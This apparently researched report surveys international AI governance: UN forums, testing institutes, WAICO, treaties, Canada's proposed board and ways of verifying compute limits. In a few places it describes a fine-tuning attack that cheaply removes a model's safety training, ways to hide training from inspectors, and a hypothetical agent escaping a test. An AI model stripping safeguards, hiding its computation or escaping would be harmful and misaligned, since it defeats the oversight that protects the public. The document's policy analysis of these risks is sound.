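The same resolution set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The panel's scientists present their findings there, and governments decide separately what to do about them.

The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its main advantage is that every UN member can attend, including the many countries with no seat in the G7 and no institute that tests models. A health minister whose hospitals buy foreign systems that read medical scans could learn there how other countries check them. The Dialogue is much less suited to urgent problems, since it could not discuss an incident in August until its next meeting eleven months later.

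Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, was more hopeful. She argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. If so, governments need to decide who will carry it out, and a yearly conference has no staff to do this.

### The network of testing institutes

Governments that test frontier models also compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members dropped "safety" from the name at the end of 2025.

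*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes these institutes as perhaps the first model of AI governance that different governments adopted in a similar form. But they were never identical. Singapore relied on its Digital Trust Centre and the EU on its AI Office, which is also a regulator. The EU may therefore open a formal investigation over a finding that Britain can only pass on to a company as advice.

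The network's most useful work so far has been joint testing. In one exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. No single institute could easily have done this, because each language needed native speakers to write the prompts and judge the answers. In another exercise, members tested agents and studied how the testers' choices affected the results.

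The number of attempts a test allows, and how it scores them, can greatly change the reported result. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 per cent. An institute that allows ten, and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, will report 89 per cent. Both have tested the same agent honestly, but a minister comparing the reports might think one country had found a far more dangerous system.

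In February 2026, the members published a consensus on evaluation practice, which could prevent much duplicated work. If Japan knows how Britain ran a test, it can rely on the result and spend its own time on a risk that nobody has examined. National regulators could also refer to the agreed methods in their guidance.

The network gives its members no right to see a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain. Both governments belonged to the network, but it had no means of settling the dispute. China, whose companies build many of the best open-weight models, was not a founding member.

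### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has promoted its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed up to it in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. Its stated purpose is to widen access to AI, help poorer countries develop the skills to use it, and close the gap between them and the leading countries.

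Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan for WAICO with fourteen other international bodies and agreements shortly before the signing. They found that Western-led groups usually select members by shared values and focus on rights and safety. WAICO is open to any sovereign state, whatever its values, and puts development first. According to the paper, no other established body combined these features.

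The researchers rated how strongly each body's founding text emphasised various principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scored −2, the G7's code of conduct −1.5, the UN panel and Dialogue together 0, and WAICO +2. The formula has three principles on one side and two on the other, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1 rather than 0. This makes small differences near the middle unreliable, but the gap between WAICO and the EU is too wide to be due to the formula alone. A more serious problem is that the researchers had to judge WAICO by its announcements. Organizations tend to promise something to everyone at launch, while a law such as the AI Act has been through years of bargaining.

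Guey and colleagues see WAICO as the start of a second centre of AI governance. They borrow the term "competitive regime creation" from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, who used it for cases where dissatisfied states build new institutions instead of working only within the old ones. Other commentators quoted in the paper are more sceptical and ask who would fund the organisation and who would make its decisions. Although four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the paper gives WAICO only one point out of five for its machinery, such as a charter, a secretariat and a budget. It gives the Council of Europe's AI convention four.

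WAICO hopes to meet a real demand. None of the eight Western-led bodies in the comparison received the top mark for attention to the development gap, and six received zero. Countries outside China's sphere of influence have raised the same issue. At a UN-backed summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that small countries share regional pools of the processors that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

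The 29 signatories are about 15 per cent of the UN's 193 members, so WAICO is far from universal. A government deciding whether to join might look first at what WAICO delivers. Others will probably follow, whatever they think of its principles, if members get processors, training and models that work in their languages. Open membership will matter much less if members mostly get conferences. A country that receives a powerful open-weight model would also need help to test it, and a development agency does not necessarily have the skills to provide that help.

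### A treaty and a questionnaire

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. The treaty's duties apply to a signatory only after it ratifies the text and the treaty takes effect.

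Under the convention, governments must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. Governments must assess risks, keep enough documentation for people to challenge decisions that affect them, and provide a remedy when a system violates someone's rights. They must also consider whether to ban some uses or place a moratorium on them.

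These duties apply most clearly to public authorities and companies acting for them. For example, the convention covers a tax office's use of a program to select people for investigation. When a private employer uses one to screen job applicants, each government may either apply the convention's duties or address the risks through other suitable measures. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence at all.

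This flexibility helped countries with very different laws agree on one text, but it leaves the rules for private developers of frontier models largely up to each country. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss the reports and make recommendations. The convention has no court of its own, so people treated unfairly by a program must still rely on domestic law.

The G7's reporting framework is aimed directly at companies, but it is voluntary. In October 2023, the seven governments agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, such as testing a model before release and reporting its limitations. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a questionnaire in which companies explain how they carry out these actions. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic,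 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. One company might write that it tests its models thoroughly, while another lists the tests and who ran them. Readers can see that the second answer is more informative, but they can't tell whether either is true. Companies can still use the framework to learn how others organise their safety work, and governments could base compulsory reports on its questions. The answers would be more useful if the network of testing institutes checked a few of them each year, with the companies' permission.

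### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

The G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the banking crisis. The board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, including those of the United States and China. No treaty gives it power over its members. It monitors risks, agrees on standards and reviews how well members apply them. Every year it also publishes a list of banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The list has a real effect because national regulators use their powers under national law to make those banks hold more capital. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and an extra requirement of 2 per cent must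 hold another $20 billion.

An AI board of this type could agree on which models need the most scrutiny and leave the testing to its members. It could also collect reports of incidents and warn everyone quickly. But the new board described by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), whereas the Financial Stability Board does not examine individual banks. A body that tested models itself would take much longer to set up, because it would need engineers, secure computers and, above all, the companies' cooperation.

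In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They support the general aim, but not necessarily Canada's version of it. Carney discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, on 17 November. The Canadian account of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (EconoTimes, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen the next day, Carney urged governments to coordinate their oversight of AI.

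The United States is the main obstacle to worldwide regulation. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later, President Trump met leading technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

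An AI board without American officials could still share methods and warnings, but it would have little influence on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even a willing administration would have trouble filling the American seat, because the United States has no regulator for frontier models comparable to the Federal Reserve in banking. The bills that would create one in the Commerce Department might help Canada's proposal more than another summit would. A looser board that agreed on a list of risky models might also be easier for the United States to accept, because national authorities would still make every decision.

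Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes Britain's presidency of the G20 as an opportunity, but argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. An advantage of the G20 is that both are already members. It also created the Financial Stability Board.

The board did not yet exist in early December 2026. Solomon told reporters on 3 December that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Canada's role has been rather modest so far. When a reporter asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*).

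The UN may start similar work. In Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries can learn from one another. Unless governments combine the two efforts, they could spend 2027 negotiating over a UN framework and a Canadian board that would both collect the same reports.

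### Are there too many bodies?

A study by Geith and colleagues, which Guey and colleagues summarise, counted more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI governance. They were concentrated in Europe, none ranked above the others, and many did much the same work.

Critics argue that so many bodies weaken one another, because a government that dislikes one forum's standards can turn to a less strict one. The number of meetings is hardest on small countries, since large ones can send a different specialist to each body. If ten bodies each met four times a year for three days, one official attending them all would spend 120 days in meetings, more than half of a working year.

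Organisations also compete for money. Oweke describes how UN agencies, as donations shrank, fought over mandates and lobbied governments to strengthen their own at the expense of others. When governments designed the scientific panel, they did not want the UN's digital office to support it alone, and turned to a group that draws on many agencies.

There is also a good case for having several bodies. Cihon and colleagues (2020), cited by Guey and colleagues, concluded that fragmentation has costs but also lets competing forums experiment and adapt. Small groups can usually agree faster. The network of testing institutes would probably have done much less if all 193 UN members had needed to approve its methods first.

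Having several bodies also gives some protection against political disputes. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership but belongs to the G7 and helped found the testing network. China takes part in the UN and leads WAICO. With only one world body for AI, either country could have stopped it from working by refusing to take part. Governments would also have had to design that body in about 2023, before agents were common, and amending a treaty takes years.

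Overlap between international bodies is more harmful in incident reporting than in scientific assessment. Two scientific reports are useful because readers can compare their conclusions. This is true even of the International AI Safety Report, which about thirty countries support, and the UN panel's work, though the two are not fully independent because Bengio chairs the report and sits on the panel. But if an agent escaped from a test and its developer had to notify four bodies with different deadlines and definitions of an incident, the developer's engineers would spend the first day filling in forms, and each body might receive a slightly different account.

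For now, the bigger problem with incident reporting is that many countries have no system for it. The World Internet Conference report found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders.

Merging the existing forums would therefore take much diplomatic effort and still leave this job undone. Governments could more easily agree on one short incident form and one office to receive it, perhaps attached to the testing network or to Canada's board, if that is created. The form might record which system was involved, what it did, whose computers it affected and whether the danger had passed. The office would need a duty to warn every affected country within hours, including countries outside the body that runs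 the office.

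## Can binding rules reach a system used worldwide?

A company could train a model in California, run it on servers in Singapore and sell access to a clinic in Nairobi. If the model gave dangerous medical advice, Kenyan officials could question the clinic, but the company might have no office, staff or bank account in Kenya. The officials could ask American authorities for help, but the United States has no federal statute on frontier models. They could block the service, but the clinic would lose any benefit it provided.

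If the company had published the model's parameters, the clinic could run the model on its own computer. Even a court in California could not then recall the model, because thousands of people would already have copies.

Governments have three main ways to regulate a system used worldwide. They can apply their own laws to foreign companies, refuse to trade with countries that regulate badly, or sign a treaty that lets inspectors check what each government is doing.

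### National laws that apply abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to a company anywhere in the world that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. Under Article 2, it also covers foreign providers and deployers when people use a system's output in the EU. A bank in Paris therefore cannot avoid the Act by having a contractor outside the EU score loan applications with a high-risk system and send back the results. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU, with an exception for some open-weight models.

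A fine is hard to collect from a company with no European assets, so control over access to the market matters more. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

Companies sometimes apply European rules worldwide, a pattern the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". The usual example is the EU's data protection regulation of 2016. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the regulation influenced company policies and government rules in at least 120 countries.

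Whether companies follow European AI rules worldwide depends largely on what it costs to keep two versions of a product. Suppose building a safeguard into a model would lose a company $10 million in sales outside Europe. If making a second model without the safeguard would cost $50 million, the company will sell the safer one everywhere. But a company has little reason to do the same elsewhere if the law only requires a report for European officials, or a filter it can switch on for European users.

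Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about which of these cases is closer to the AI Act. One side argues that companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply with the privacy law, whereas they can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so separate versions would be expensive. Both are probably right about different duties, so a clinic in Nairobi is more likely to benefit from a European rule about how a model behaves than from one about what its provider must document.

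A company can also choose not to offer a product in Europe. Meta's licences for several image-processing Llama models released since 2024 withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU. Such exclusions deny Europeans the product and leave users elsewhere without European safeguards. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the European market, the second company takes on the provider's duties.

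Few other governments have copied the duties that the EU's law places on model developers. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only the EU had binding rules in all four areas they studied: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. No other jurisdiction had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. South Korea came closest to the EU, with binding duties to assess and manage risks. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria had drafted rules that would make assessments compulsory but had not passed them by the end of July 2026.

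Prohibitions in the survey covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so officials usually have to wait until someone misuses it. The results make the EU look somewhat better than it should, because the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the figures do not represent the whole world. Still, Kenya had no binding rule in any of the four areas, and officials there would have to rely on general medical and consumer law.

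### Models that nobody can recall

Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, much as it had against OpenAI, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the parameters of its R1 model, so anyone in Italy could still download the model and run it on a rented server.

The AI Act treats publishing a model for download as placing it on the market. Free open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they fall into the strictest tier. If the Commission ordered a provider to withdraw such a model, the provider could delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it could not delete the copies on private computers. A duty to test the model is therefore useful mainly before publication.

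People can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. The attack worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could retrain only through OpenAI's own service. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting publication does not fix the underlying weakness. This is a good argument for regulating retraining services too, but open-weight models are more dangerous, because OpenAI can inspect a customer's examples and close the account, while nobody can do this for a downloaded model.

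Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more persuasive about who would lose from restrictions. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres that offer AI processors. A hospital elsewhere can download a small open-weight model and adapt it to the local language, even though nobody in the country could have trained one. Without such models, it would depend on a foreign company's service and might have to send its patients' data abroad.

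Gomes also expects restrictions to drive people towards suppliers that nobody supervises. American prosecutors said in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia processors. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. These figures show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase harm. A ban that prevented 90 of 100 dangerous uses would make the public safer even if officials could no longer see the other ten.

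A ban in one country also achieves little if an equally capable model is available from another. A regulator deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights could therefore ask what the model would let people do that existing open-weight models do not. Under this test, a developer could publish a chatbot that is slightly better at Swahili than existing models, but should keep a model on its own servers if it could help an amateur make a pathogen and no published model could.

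Liability law helps only partly once a model has been published. The EU's new Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A patient harmed by a volunteer's altered model would normally have to sue the company, if any, that built it into a product.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed a way to pressure governments that regulate badly. Their plan covers civilian AI and excludes systems that states build for their armies or intelligence services. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

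Countries with leading AI industries would first set up their own regulators and help others to do the same. Governments would then agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization to audit each country's regulator. The auditors would check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. For example, they might ask whether the regulator had licensed every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips, and how it had responded when a data centre broke the conditions of its licence.

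Countries that passed would receive a certificate. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. In the strictest version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to get a certificate. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each would rather let another bear the burden. Under the strictest version, a government that dropped its bans would risk losing its own certificate.

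Suppose a country sells $10 billion of AI products abroad each year, and proper regulation would cost it $500 million. If members of the organisation buy 60 per cent of those products, the country risks losing $6 billion in sales by staying out, so it will probably join. If they buy only 3 per cent, it risks losing $300 million and may prefer not to join.

Aviation already works in much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the American regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that do badly.

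Even a list without legal force can harm a country's economy. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list". In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. The prospect of such a loss gives countries a strong incentive to improve their controls, but it is a heavy penalty for a poor country whose regulator is merely short of staff.

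Software is harder to stop than an aircraft, which has to land at an airport where officials can check its papers. A furniture maker might use a model from an uncertified country to plan its deliveries, and customs officers could not detect this by inspecting the furniture. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and that trade rules would have to develop. A ban limited to chips and large online services would be easier to enforce than one covering every product made with the help of AI.

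The plan also needs the largest markets to take part. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few of them left, others might follow. If the United States never joined, members would have to give up ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini or ignore their own rule, and most would surely ignore it.

The case for using trade rests partly on a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims, with trade and finance treaties the main exceptions. Trade penalties may explain the difference, or governments may sign trade treaties mostly when they already intend to keep them.

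### A treaty with inspectors

A treaty could go further and let inspectors visit the places where companies train models. Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their example. Governments approved its statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded its role. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras to monitor the material. If material is missing, the agency can refer the country to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to act.

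Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for such agreements and wrote their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would set a threshold of training compute above which a developer needed close supervision. Public AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Unless the institutes were convinced that the model's risks were acceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause.

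Under the proposed treaty, accredited private auditors would check developers' security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have the treaty cover military models, and they think it would be ineffective unless both the United States and China joined.

Because testing would start during development, the treaty would clearly cover a company's internal experiments. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act does. But the institutes would have a difficult job. The British one warned in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Two institutes might interpret the same results differently, especially if a pause would cost only one country's companies money. The treaty would need to set out in advance how to settle such disputes.

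### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres had not trained a model above the limit without permission. They would also have to look for secret data centres and trace where new chips had gone.

How hard a computing limit is to enforce depends on how low it is set. The lowest threshold in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed was 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Another proposal's lowest threshold was 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times higher. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. One chip would reach 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about a month, and 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> in the same time. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of buildings with 10,000 chips, but to enforce the lower limit they would have to watch almost every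 computer room in the world.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check whether a country is complying with an agreement. Governments could use five of them with little or no help from that country: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial records. Three more are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which could take place if the country agreed. The last two rely on chips that would report their own location or any forbidden use.

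Each method has a weakness. A government could put a data centre underground, hide its electricity use inside a power plant or buy chips through shell companies. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended using several methods together. A government that hid a data centre from satellites, for example, would still have to obtain the chips without being detected.

Two years later, Ansari (2026) rated how ready 20 such mechanisms were in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Cloud companies already keep records of which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software has also detected AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who disguised the training.

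Even software that could tell AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a country's data centres run 10,000 large computing jobs in a month, 100 of which are AI training. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900 jobs. Inspectors would then have to investigate 590 jobs, most of them work such as weather forecasts and drug simulations.

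A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would give better evidence, but nobody had a working prototype. The H100 counts its own operations, but its designers added the counters for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a proper meter, and four more years for it to become widespread. If they had started in April 2026, when the study appeared, meters would have become common between late 2031 and spring 2034. A few companies now make nearly all the most advanced chips, so governments could require meters at the factory. Ansari expects this to become harder as more manufacturers appear.

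Ansari thinks it may be enough that nobody can break the meters without leaving traces, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Until such meters exist, a treaty would have to rely on customs records, reports from cloud companies and visits to the largest sites. These could reveal a big undeclared data centre, but not prove what a declared one had been calculating.

### Is nuclear control a good model?

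*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons have one purpose while businesses and governments use AI for many, that private companies do much of the AI research, and that experts disagree more about the danger of AI. Every new bomb also needs more uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, but anyone with a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Controls on chips can therefore limit who trains a model much better than who uses it afterwards.

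Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what fails. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead and rejected it. Hatz discusses one account in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. China would have good reason to reject an AI treaty that froze the present order, and it is unclear whether China and the United States yet see a shared interest in restraint.

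Negotiations over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, suggest that a treaty could be slow to negotiate. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process for reaching a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

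Governments might agree on rules for civilian AI faster than on rules for weapons. The weapons talks require consensus, so a single government can block them, and armies dislike giving up a possible advantage. Trager and colleagues expected military agreements to be slow and recommended starting with civilian systems. But a government could then move a forbidden training run into a military programme, where civilian inspectors could not check it.

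The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took much less time. Governments agreed on a general convention in 1985 and on binding cuts in 1987, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Its negotiators had an advantage over AI negotiators because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the harmful chemicals, while a company that gives up training a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell.

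### Who would agree to it?

Governments may not want foreign inspectors in their most advanced laboratories. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the nuclear agency to learn technical secrets. Auditing a country's regulator is less intrusive, but other governments then have to trust what that regulator reports about the country's companies.

International control could also give too much power to whoever runs it. Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would allow only one joint laboratory to build the most powerful models. Their own treaty makes no exception for such a laboratory, which would face the same tests as a company. Chips that stop working without a licence would create a similar danger, since the government issuing the licences could shut down another country's computers during a dispute. Requiring several governments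 to approve each shutdown would reduce this risk, though it would slow the response to a real emergency.

Poorer countries have reason to distrust a club of rich ones, and Hatz notes that people criticise nuclear controls on the same grounds. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation they propose could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff, and help to share safe AI. Gomes also supports an international body with some of the nuclear agency's functions, provided that it widens access as well as restricting it. Negotiators could delay the trade bans until members had delivered the promised help. Otherwise a country might lose its supply of chips years before it received any benefit.

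American refusal to accept binding rules is the hardest problem. Schwab and colleagues summarise the writer Anton Leicht's view that no international agreement can bind a US government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. This is sensible advice for regulating how hospitals and employers use AI, but it would not have stopped an American company's agent from entering an Australian government portal.

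In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them control the pace of frontier development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*). In November the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Voter surveys linked the result partly to concern about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. The British parliamentary committee that found ten gaps in the country's law has called for an international convention in 2027.

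The election changes less than European officials might hope. The United States can ratify a treaty only if the president wants to and two thirds of the senators voting agree. Congress could instead put a testing requirement or a trade condition into an ordinary law, but President Trump could veto it.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin and let others join later. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan, for example, could accept one another's test results and refuse to buy any model for public services that none of them had tested. An American company could still train any model at home, but without a test it could not sell that model to public hospitals, schools and ministries in about thirty countries.
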